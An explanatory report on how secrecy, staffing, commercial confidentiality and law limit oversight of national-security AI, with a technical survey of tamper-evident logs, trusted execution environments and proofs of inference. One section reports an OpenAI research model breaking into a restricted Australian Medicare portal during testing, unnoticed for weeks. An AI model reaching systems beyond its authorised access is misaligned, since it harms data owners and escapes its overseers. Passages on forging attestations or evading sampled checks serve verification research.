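GAO's April audit, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), examined the Department of Defense alongside the Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. Officials at all five said they had too little access to technical experts and had trouble securing rights to data and testing AI before and after buying it. GAO also studied 13 purchases in depth, four of them at the Department of Defense.

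A tool that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used to assess building damage from aerial images had much the same weakness as the hypothetical launcher-spotting tool. Staff found that it had trouble distinguishing between types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the fault, although no secrecy rule prevented them from doing so. Other staff using the same contract might therefore never have learned of it. FEMA has since retired the tool.

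Maven, a Department of Defense program that finds potential targets in imagery, is a useful comparison because it also analyzes overhead images, and much of its work is classified. The department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, and officials found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They have since been adding performance measures to new contracts. GAO presents Maven as a program that learned from its early mistakes.

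On this evidence, the more secret program was better at recording what went wrong. But Maven has also had more money and more time to improve, so comparing two programs can't establish how secrecy affects oversight.

GAO's method also limits the wider comparison. The auditors started with problems that a majority of the five agencies mentioned, then checked that all five had them. This would have excluded a difficulty peculiar to defense work, such as moving test data between classification levels. The audit is good evidence that agencies can have these problems without much secrecy, but it can't show that secrecy adds nothing.

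Civilian agencies have also struggled to list their AI systems correctly. In an earlier audit, GAO received inventories from 20 agencies and told 15 of them to fix theirs. The Department of Defense's exemption from the public inventory covers even its unclassified systems, so the public may lack information about something as routine as a payroll chatbot.

### Private companies keep auditors out too

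Outside government, auditors often lack access for commercial reasons. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on auditing how an AI model works with other software, its users and its surroundings. Nearly 75 percent took an internal approach, in which people inside the organization do the checking. Only about a quarter discussed involving outside vendors, even though a vendor may hold the data or model that an auditor needs.

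One audit covered AI development at AstraZeneca, a drug company that obtained some of its training data and models from partners. This limited what the company and its auditors could examine. A defense agency that buys a closed model faces a similar difficulty even if nothing is classified.

The review is weaker evidence about how organizations behave, because about two-thirds of the documents propose an audit method rather than report using an existing one. But Davis and colleagues also point to a medical-device program that gives regulators full access to the systems they audit. Companies in that industry have trade secrets too, so commercial confidentiality doesn't have to prevent inspection.

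#### The Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

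OpenAI's agent got into an Australian Medicare portal in June, but OpenAI did not notice until mid-August, when it was reviewing earlier training and testing activity after a different incident. On September 10 it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs the portal. Staff read the email the next day and told Australia's signals intelligence agency on September 15, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

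The government waited 84 days to hear from OpenAI. For roughly the first eight weeks, the company had not spotted the breach in its own records, and it spent most of the next four investigating. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

Monitoring and incident reporting both failed even though no air gap separated OpenAI from its own model and no classification rule stopped the company from warning Australia. The lack of secrecy did help afterwards. Ministers released the email, and within weeks journalists could date almost every step. The public would have been much less likely to get such a timeline if the model had broken into a classified network.

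#### The dismissed researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

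The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

No independent finding has settled which account is right. If the researchers are right, a company can restrict what an outside evaluator hears without relying on government secrecy rules. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company was enforcing ordinary limits on sensitive information, though an evaluator would still have to work around them. The case is stronger evidence that commercial confidentiality can cause conflict over oversight than that it hid a particular danger.

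### Weighing the causes

Secrecy is most likely to be the main cause of an oversight gap when an overseer or supplier has the skill and time to check a system but is not allowed to see its inputs, outputs or results. It explains much less when the people with access never wrote a requirement, held a meeting or recorded a fault. The NSA's false reports to the surveillance court fit the second case, because people with access to the program wrote and reviewed them.

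Public evidence probably understates the harm secrecy does, because failures inside compartmented programs are the least likely to become public. This is a reason to doubt a low estimate, but it doesn't support any particular higher one.

The grades in the table show how well public evidence connects each cause to a shortfall in oversight. "Strong" means an official finding or several independent sources support the connection, and "moderate" means at least one documented case or official account supports it. "Weak" means the connection rests mainly on reasoning or on a disputed case. The grades measure the evidence, so a cause graded weak could still be important. Management priorities have their own row because they account for so much of what GAO found.

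| Cause | Interpretability | Monitoring | Incident reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy | Weak: it keeps classified inputs from researchers, but nobody has measured the effect | Moderate: Anthropic can't read Claude Gov's prompts, and the Marine Corps lacked tools on classified systems | Weak: the rules limit who can read a report, but no public case shows an AI failure going unrepaired for this reason |
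| Staffing | Weak: agencies report too few technical experts, but not for this work in particular | Moderate: most Responsible AI posts were empty, and the testing office lost half its staff | Weak: no public case traces a lost report to a vacancy |
| Legal exemption | None: the inventory exemption doesn't affect access to a model's internals | Moderate: the public has no inventory of defense systems to ask about | Weak: an unlisted system's failures are harder to request, but no case shows a report lost this way |
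| Commercial confidentiality | Strong: the Air Force reported opaque vendor models, and civilian auditors face similar limits | Moderate: reliance on partners limited the AstraZeneca audit | Weak: the reasons for OpenAI's dismissals are in dispute |
| Model opacity | Strong: even people with the weights usually can't explain an answer | Weak: staff can count errors without explaining them | Weak: it makes a fault harder to diagnose, but not to report |
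| Management priorities | None: no public case connects them to this work | Strong: the coordinating council lapsed while officials did other work, and four projects had no requirements that matched the tenets | Strong: GAO found that four agencies, including the Department of Defense, did not require staff to record lessons from AI purchases |

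## Can people with clearances do the checking for everyone else?

Secrecy causes part of the oversight gap, and the usual remedy for that part is to give a few people access. A cleared overseer examines the secret system and reports her conclusions to people who aren't allowed to see it. They can't check her evidence, so they have to trust that she was able to do the job.

To check the hypothetical launcher-spotting tool, a cleared inspector would need access to both the flags on the Secret network and the follow-up reports in the compartment. She would need the technical skill to calculate a false-alarm rate and ask why it had risen. She would also need enough independence to report bad news without losing her job, and enough authority to make the unit fix the tool or stop using it. Finally, she would have to publish at least a sentence about her findings, because otherwise the public couldn't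 tell whether the tool had passed inspection or had never been inspected.

None of the main bodies fully meets all five conditions.

| Body | Access | Technical skill | Independence | Power to compel a remedy | Public output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US inspectors general | Broad, but the Defense Secretary can stop an inquiry on security grounds | Varies by office | The president can remove them | Recommendations only | Reports, often redacted |
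| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records, mainly on counterterrorism | Small staff | The president removed three members in 2025 | Advice only | Public reports |
| US congressional committees | Largely what agencies tell them | Few technical staff | Separate from the executive | Budgets, subpoenas and new laws | Hearings and reports |
| Britain's IPCO | Broad, with one refusal that ministers later reversed | An expert panel joins some inspections | Led by senior judges, funded through a ministry | Can block many warrants | Annual report |
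| The Netherlands' CTIVD | Direct access to the agencies' systems | Own staff, and can hire experts | Chooses its own inquiries | Binding on a few matters | Must publish what it can |
| Canada's NSIRA | Everything except Cabinet confidences | Can inspect technical systems | Separate from the agencies it reviews | Recommendations only | Published reviews |

### American overseers since the removals of 2025

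In January 2025, President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Department of Defense. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September, a federal judge ruled that the removals were unlawful. She did not reinstate the inspectors general, because Trump could then have given the notice and removed them again.

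Their offices kept their legal powers. In December 2025, the Defense Department inspector general's office, under an acting head, published a report finding that Defense Secretary Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of a coming strike in Yemen from his personal phone over Signal, a commercial messaging app. The office could therefore still publish unwelcome findings about him, but he declined an interview, and the inspector general had no power to discipline him. Anyone who now takes an inspector general's job also knows that the president may dismiss her and that she may not get the job back even if she wins in court.

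The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board fared worse. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 the administration removed its three Democratic members, leaving one. Without a quorum, the board can't open new inquiries or adopt reports, though its staff can continue some existing work. A judge ruled in May that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold in July. The president nominates the members, so he largely decides whether the board has a quorum.

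Even a full board would not cover most military AI, because its legal mandate is mainly counterterrorism. Patel cites the board's review of airport facial recognition as relevant experience, but thinks it would need a much larger mission and budget to check national security AI in general.

The congressional committees are harder for a president to weaken. Their members answer to voters and can cut a program's budget, but they struggle to know what to ask. In the Miller Center excerpt, Deeks writes that Congress was "woefully undereducated about AI" until at least mid-2023, and that it has long struggled to understand complex technology even after gaining access to secret programs. Officials may not be able to help much, since many of those interviewed by staff of the National Security Commission on AI readily admitted they did not understand the basics.

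Deeks also doubts that legislators want to restrain these systems, since both parties regard AI as essential to competition with China. But one interested member can get answers that a committee has not sought. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on a new Pentagon committee meant to plan for advanced AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) argue in *The NDAA* that such sustained attention could keep the Pentagon committee from becoming a formality.

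### What the 2026 defense act lets overseers see

Congress also included some checks on AI in the defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Four provisions directly concern oversight by people with clearances.

| Section | Who learns something | What they learn | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1061 | The defense committees | Why the department waived its autonomous weapons policy, for which weapon and for how long | Within 30 days of each waiver |
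| 1533 | The defense committees | How far the department has got in assessing its AI models | Within 30 days of completing each of four steps, due between June 2026 and January 2028 |
| 6602 | Each intelligence agency | How well its own AI performs, and whether it is safe and lawful | Continuing duty |
| 6603 | Intelligence agencies that buy or use AI | Which tests a model should pass for common uses | Once the standards exist |

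#### Waivers for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review certain weapons before formal development and again before use. The strictest review applies to weapons that can choose and attack targets without further human action. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Section 1061 requires the department to notify the defense committees in writing of each waiver. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, so a committee could publish the main text without waiting for a declassification review.

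Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department doesn't have to send another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. An earlier law requires annual reports on autonomous weapons through 2029, but an old waiver might not appear in them.

Congress could also learn less if the policy changes. Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days. If the new version requires less review, fewer weapons will need a waiver, and the committees will receive fewer notices even if the military is using more autonomous weapons. The launcher-spotting tool would never produce a notice, because it only flags vehicles and leaves the decision to an analyst.

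#### Assessing the Pentagon's models

Section 1533, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), required the department to create an assessment team by June 1, 2026. The department must also choose offices to lead on particular uses of AI by January 1, 2027, finish a standard assessment method by June 1, 2027, and assess all its "major" AI systems by January 1, 2028.

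Only the first deadline has passed, and it is unclear whether the department met it. The act doesn't require a public announcement. The act also set an April 1 deadline for creating the planning committee that interested Banks. By June 30, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that the committee existed.

The duty to brief Congress has two weaknesses. The 30 days begin when the department completes a step, so missing a deadline doesn't itself make a briefing due. And the briefing has to cover only the department's progress in carrying out the section. Officials could satisfy it by reporting that they had assessed 40 systems, without saying how often any of them was wrong. Legislators can ask for more, and the performance standards and testing procedures that the framework must include would give them something specific to ask about.

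A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and its failure or compromise could do serious damage. A targeting tool used by 40 analysts would not qualify, though a personnel system might. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. Secrecy makes this more likely, because a compartment limits how many people can use a tool and so can keep it below the threshold for assessment.

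#### Tracking and testing in the intelligence agencies

Section 6602 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track the performance of the AI they buy or build, including its accuracy, safety, fairness and lawfulness. Section 6603 adds testing standards for common uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes both sections but gives no deadline for either and mentions no duty to send the results to Congress. The sections may help an overseer mainly because agencies now have to create records she can request.

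*The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) calls this framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's guidance, which specified risks to assess and called for independent reviews. Trump has since rescinded that guidance, so the thinner statute has become more important. Toh also notes that section 6602 requires agencies to draft template contract terms on rights to technical data but doesn't require them to use those terms. An agency could therefore still buy a model that its inspector general can't examine.

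The act also depends on a department whose leaders want fewer delays. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, contrasts the act's safety provisions with Hegseth's AI strategy, which sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" and calls for weighing risks as if the country were at war. Kraus thinks the assessments may focus less on safety than the text of section 1533 suggests.

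### What Deeks would add

Deeks wants Congress to go much further. She proposes a statute that would limit how agencies use high-risk AI and require them to report on it, as they already report covert actions and risky cyber operations. They would also have to notify Congress of certain decisions involving AI, much as presidents must when they send troops into hostilities. The law would keep AI out of nuclear command and control, and a new joint committee would bring together legislators who specialize in AI.

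Patel supports reporting to Congress but asks what the reports would contain. Legislators could receive a list of systems, their outputs, case studies or simulations, but might lack the expertise to judge any of them. Congress could adapt notification rules to software that runs all day by requiring a report whenever a system's error rate passed a set limit. This would work only if the agency measured that rate.

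A joint committee could help detect faults that affect several compartments. If its members and staff had access to all six programs that share a model, they could notice an increase in errors that would look like chance within any single program. But the committee would need unusually broad access, and existing committees would have to give up some of their control.

Deeks also wants a board of experts modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. A permanent technical staff would suit AI oversight better than occasional briefings. But the existing board's experience since 2025 shows that expertise and clearances are of little use if the president can leave the seats empty.

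#### What the courts and agencies could disclose

Deeks expects the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to ask about a system's training data and error rates when the government seeks permission to monitor someone. Patel isn't sure it would, and suggests that Congress require the government to provide this information. The NSA's alert list supports Patel's doubt, since the court accepted a false description of that much simpler software for more than two years.

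The court could also examine AI when it reviews the general rules for Section 702 surveillance, which targets foreigners abroad without individual court orders. The program had nearly 300,000 targets in 2024, so conditions on one piece of software could affect many people. Congress has already required officials to review the court's most significant opinions for declassification, and Patel argues that the release of these opinions shows agencies can disclose more about secret programs than they usually admit.

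Deeks calls for "radical transparency" from the executive branch about why it uses AI and how it tests AI systems. Patel is not optimistic, because such explanations could easily become boilerplate. She would rather strengthen the agencies' own privacy and civil liberties offices by setting minimum staffing levels, reserving some staff for evaluating AI, and having them answer directly to congressional committees. The chief AI officers at these agencies have to promote AI as well as check it. Patel suggests separating the two jobs, but worries that the people doing the checking might then be shut out of operations.

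### Foreign review bodies

British, Canadian and Dutch overseers have started to examine AI in intelligence work. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees how about 600 public authorities use surveillance powers. It is unusually powerful because its judges must approve many warrants before they take effect. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the judges refused 13 of roughly 7,900 applications. They asked for more information in 93 cases and then approved most of them. The low refusal rate could mean that the applications were good or that the judges were lenient.

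In 2024 IPCO defined which AI systems it would examine, including tools that help officials apply for warrants, analyze the data they collect, or decide what to share or delete. The definition also covers AI features in ordinary office software, which should make it harder for an agency to overlook a system because nobody bought it as AI. Inspectors now use this definition on visits, but IPCO has not yet reported their findings in its annual report for 2024.

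Members of IPCO's technology panel joined inspections at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* asks whether such a small group can scrutinize these agencies effectively. IPCO's budget also fell about 4 percent, to £15.31 million, in 2025–26, and it warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give IPCO's commissioner certain assessments, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner objected but had to wait many months for the documents, despite having a clear legal mandate. The government released them in September 2024, and the commissioner told the public about the dispute. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, or ISC (2025), complains of a "long-standing inadequacy" in its own resources and remit, though it welcomes the first signs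 of government action.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can look across many departments, so it is better placed than a single inspector general to notice a fault they share. Its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) opened in October 2025 with a letter to 13 ministers. The reviewers plan to find out how each department defines, uses and governs AI, and may inspect some systems themselves. But NSIRA can only make recommendations and track whether departments follow them.

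### A Dutch review of secret databases

The Dutch review committee, CTIVD, has published the most useful example of what a cleared overseer can tell the public. It checks whether the civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and MIVD, obey the law. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), CTIVD has direct access to the services' systems, and their staff must answer its questions and can be made to testify under oath.

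CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) examines how the services handle bulk datasets, which are large collections of personal data, sometimes with millions of entries, mostly about people the services have no reason to investigate. The services might use one to find out who owns a phone number, or analyze travel records to identify unknown threats.

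CTIVD found that nobody had central control over the datasets. Some departments did not recognize that a collection qualified as a bulk dataset, so they did not apply the extra safeguards. Several employees unlawfully had access to restricted data after their permission had ended or without ever having had permission. The services themselves had discovered and reported most of these cases.

The logs showed who had searched for which data, which would help to trace a leak. Their more basic weakness was that they often couldn't show whether the person had permission at the time, because the access rules had changed or the employee had moved to another department. They also made it hard to tell whether someone had only looked at a record or had used it. An AI assistant that ran thousands of searches for its users would make these gaps more serious.

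Some departments used bulk datasets for "support" work, which can include improving models and software, without following the rules on access and retention. The services argued that only a few employees could see this data. CTIVD agreed that the restriction gave people some protection, but found no legal basis for the exception and ruled the practice unlawful. If the exception were allowed, an agency could avoid the rules on personal data by describing its use as model development.

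The reviewers also studied a few datasets closely and found no sign of improper algorithms. This is reassuring about those datasets, but staff used them for targeted searches on details such as names or numbers, so it is little evidence about more complex analysis. In September 2025, CTIVD announced a separate study to map how the services use AI and automated data analysis and decide whether a full legal review is needed.

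#### What publication achieved

CTIVD's report on bulk datasets has no secret version or annex. It describes unlawful access, inadequate logs and poor management without identifying a single target, which suggests that an American inspector general could publish similar findings about an AI system. Some subjects can't be reported on publicly, however. In 2025 CTIVD withheld from the public an entire report on how the AIVD had treated one man and sent it only to a parliamentary committee.

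Publication let outsiders join the argument. In *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom counted 13 recommendations and complained that CTIVD had found similar problems before. The government replied that the services were building software to end access automatically when a permission expires, and would improve their logs.

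CTIVD can't always make the services comply. In December 2023 it told them that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with private companies had no proper legal basis. The ministers responsible disagreed, so in February 2025 CTIVD took the dispute to parliament. The services then promised to write new policy rules, due in early 2026. CTIVD can make binding decisions on a few matters, such as whether the services may keep certain bulk datasets longer.

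Dutch law may also be moving away from advance checks. Rathenau Instituut's *Veiligheid en grondrechten in balans* (2026), a submission to parliament from a technology research institute, warns that a temporary law removes prior independent approval for automated analysis of one type of bulk data. The government is using that law as a model for its permanent replacement. Reviews could still find misuse, but only after the analysis had taken place.

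### Can company employees be the overseers?

OpenAI has promised to keep cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop," which would put highly skilled technical staff close to the system. They could recognize a failing classifier or a badly chosen threshold faster than almost any inspector general. But their access depends on the contract and on which programs admit them, and the government redacted the section of the February 2026 contract that may set out their oversight rights.

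Suppose one of these engineers finds that a unit is using the model to monitor American protesters. She can tell suitably cleared colleagues or use the channels open to other whistleblowers, though the rules of a special access program may limit what she can tell Congress. She can't give the details to OpenAI's chief executive unless he has access too, even though he might have to decide whether to end the contract.

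A contract could partly solve this by letting her send an agreed unclassified message, such as "red line one breached". The company could then demand an investigation or suspend the service without learning whom the unit was monitoring. But the department might regard even that message as classified, because it would reveal what the unit was doing.

She also has little independence. The company that pays her wants to keep the government as a customer, and the government controls her access to the secret network. Patel doubts that technology companies will restrain the agencies, since the companies are pushing for wider use of AI and may misrepresent how well their own systems work. Cleared employees are therefore valuable to an independent overseer as witnesses and technical advisers, but they are a poor substitute for one.

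### When a cleared agency vouches for a secret

A government agency can also check a claim based on secret evidence and publicly confirm it. Suppose an AI company says that an unreleased model has found a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The company gives the details only to governments, so outside experts can't check the discovery. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then examines the evidence and announces that the weakness is real.

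The agency has plenty of technical skill, since it is part of GCHQ. It has no product to sell, so its word would add something to the company's own claim. But its independence is limited because GCHQ breaks codes as well as protecting them, and could benefit if foreign targets kept using weak ones. IPCO oversees how GCHQ makes decisions about vulnerabilities in technology, which gives the public a second cleared overseer to rely on.

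Such a confirmation would be most useful if people could act on it without knowing the secret. For example, if the agency also named a safe replacement, banks could start switching to it. But nobody outside could tell which systems were most exposed unless the agency named the weak algorithms.

A mathematical weakness is also easier to vouch for than a military AI system. An expert who knows the method can check the argument or try the attack on an example, and the result will still hold next year. But if an inspector had confirmed in the first month that the launcher-spotting tool had a 1 percent false-alarm rate, that finding would no longer have held once the unit moved to the farming district.

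## Can an auditor check a system without seeing its secrets?

Some technical tools let an agency or supplier prove a narrow fact about a secret to someone who never sees it, for example that nobody has changed a log entry since March. This reduces how much outsiders must rely on a cleared inspector's word.

Tamper-evident logs are well established and take little computing, while proving that a large model gave a particular answer can take about 70 times as much computing as producing the answer.

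### Logs that nobody can quietly change

Whoever controls an ordinary log file can edit it. A tamper-evident log uses a hash function to make later edits detectable. The function turns a record of any length into a short number, called a hash, which is typically 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the record gives a completely different hash. If the hash function is sound, nobody can find a second record with the same hash.

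The agency hashes each record, groups the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The root depends on every record, so the agency can commit to the contents of a whole log by giving an outsider the 32-byte root.

Suppose a targeting system has logged 1,048,576 events (2²⁰) by the end of March, and the unit gives an auditor the root. In June she investigates a burned truck and asks for the record of the flag that preceded the strike. The unit sends her the record and 20 more hashes, *s*₁ to *s*₂₀, one for each round of pairing. She hashes the record to get *h*₀ and then computes

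*h*₁ = H(*h*₀, *s*₁), *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *s*₂), …, *h*₂₀ = H(*h*₁₉, *s*₂₀),

where H is the hash function. If *h*₂₀ matches the root she received in March, the record was in the log then and nobody has altered it since. The 20 hashes take up 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. A log twice as long would need only one more hash.

The auditor learns nothing useful about the other 1,048,575 records, as long as the unit adds a random number to each record before hashing it. Without that number, if a record could contain only "launcher" or "no launcher", anyone could hash both phrases and see which one matched.

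A matching root doesn't show that the record was true. The NSA's false description of its alert list could have sat unaltered in such a log from 2006 to 2009. A matching root also doesn't show that the unit logged every event. To find omissions, the auditor needs a list of events from another source, such as strike reports. If 10 percent of strikes are missing from the log and she looks up 30 strikes chosen at random, the chance that she finds all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent.

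A root proves very little if the unit waits until an investigation begins to send it out, but sending one every night leaves the unit less than a day to rewrite an embarrassing record.

Hashing a million records takes an ordinary computer a few seconds at most, and web browsers have relied on public Merkle-tree logs of website certificates for years. Getting agencies to keep the records at all is harder. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes logs as the level of proof that companies can offer an auditor in production today, but notes that Amazon's Bedrock AI service does not log requests by default.

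### Testing a private model on private questions

A log records what a system did, but a tester usually wants to run the model herself, which normally requires one side to reveal a secret. A supplier that hands over its weights could lose its most valuable asset. If the tester sends her questions to the supplier instead, its next model may be trained on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models.

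A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that shields data in use, can protect both sides' secrets. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip. When the protected area starts, the chip hashes the software it has loaded and uses the secret to sign the result, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The tester checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the software she expected. She also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that she can detect an old attestation. If the source code is public, she or someone she trusts can rebuild the software and confirm that it has the same hash.

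The model's owner makes the same checks. Both sides then send their material over encrypted connections, and the software runs the test, releases the overall scores and shuts down. While the software runs, the chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key, which it destroys at the end.

Each side may also want to hide its code, but hidden code could smuggle out the other side's data. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only operations on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the protected area.

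#### The pilots

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the method with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the trial involved no real secrets. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was five questions from a public biology set.

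The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside testers had examined a Gemini Flash Lite model, one of Google's smaller commercial models, on Google's cloud. The nonprofit AVERI used unpublished safety prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's answers.

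Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5 percent. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements ranging from 2.9 percent when a chip handled 64 requests at once to 15.4 percent when it handled one.

The same method could help with the hypothetical launcher-spotting tool, whose flags and follow-up reports had different access rules. Software in a TEE could match them and release only the totals, such as 45 correct flags out of 145, without showing either office the other's records. But the machine would hold compartmented data while it ran, so security officials would have to approve it, and they might reasonably want the method tested on something less sensitive first.

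#### Who could still cheat

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) reduce the number of parties a tester has to trust, but she must still trust the chip. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the protection. In the Gemini pilots, however, Google both owned the model and ran the cloud, so the testers relied on the chips alone to keep their prompts from Google.

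Researchers have broken hardware protections of this kind several times, in some cases extracting the keys that sign attestations. Someone with a stolen key can forge an attestation that a machine is running approved software while it runs something else. Manufacturers fix some flaws with updates, but attacks by people with physical access to the machine are harder to stop. According to noze, Nvidia excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the attacks its H100 chip is meant to resist.

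This is a serious limitation on a classified network, because the agency keeps the machines in its own building. A TEE there could protect a supplier's weights from a curious technician. It would give an inspector weaker evidence if the agency were determined to deceive her, unless she could seal the machine or keep it somewhere neutral.

Somebody also has to examine the software that the attestation identifies. NCC Group (2025) used ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Google's Private AI Compute service, and the review did not cover the underlying AMD hardware platform. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, a 2026 proposal for public-sector attestation, adds that the list of approved software has to be up to date. On an air-gapped network, an inspector might have to carry in the current list.

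Testing one model well is of little use if the agency then runs a different one. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes publishing attested results in a registry so that users can check that the model answering them passed. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies attestation to the safety filter around a model. OpenAI could in principle use this approach to show that its safety stack was running on a classified network, but the filter might still have missed every violation.

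These methods are being used in working pilots. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, the civilian agency that houses the U.S. Commerce Department's AI testing center, is developing evaluation methods with OpenMined.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why it is true, and it does not depend on a secret inside a chip. For a language model, the statement is that a model with certain weights produced a given reply from a given prompt. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to a reply, and the recipient checks the proof against the commitment.

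The prover writes the model's arithmetic as an enormous set of equations and encodes them as polynomials. The checker doesn't need to repeat the arithmetic, because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. Suppose the degree is about a million (2²⁰) and the checker tests one point chosen at random from 2¹²⁴. A false calculation then passes with a probability of at most

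2²⁰ / 2¹²⁴ = 2⁻¹⁰⁴,

which is small enough to ignore. Real systems combine many such checks and add random values to hide the weights.

These proofs were impractical for large models until recently. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that an earlier system would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply (a token is a word or part of a word) from a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 23 days for the commitments. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype for checking that a reply came from the promised model. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

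*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the system's speed and cost. Two other systems appeared the same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) and Song's FlashProve-Next, which checks random samples of a model's computation.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
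| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | One reply in 450 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 times per GPU, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested | 41 to 50 times | About 103 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB | 141 MB | 8.4 MB |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds | 19 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them | Designed to, but the security argument for this version is incomplete |

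The systems prove different things, so their speeds aren't directly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, though an optional setting checks a whole stored reply against a looser standard. A Sable proof covers every token. At its default settings, FlashProve-Next accepts a reply even if just under half of the computation was wrong. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, about 6.6 times as many.

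FlashProve and Sable also generate proofs for a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. An agency would have to use that version in its daily work, and testers would have to evaluate that same version. Solberg found that the simplified 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time, although simplified versions of two related models scored within 1.6 percentage points of their originals on a standard knowledge test.

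Errors in the proving software are another risk. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol is secure. According to Pogorelec, they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

#### The cost for a classified service

Suppose an agency wanted a proof for each of 200,000 daily requests of 1,024 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, that would occupy about 22 Nvidia H100 chips full time and produce 3.8 terabytes of proofs a day. Proving a random 1 percent would need less than a quarter of one chip's time. The agency would have to commit to all the records before anyone chose the sample. Otherwise, it could use the correct model only for the requests it expected to prove.

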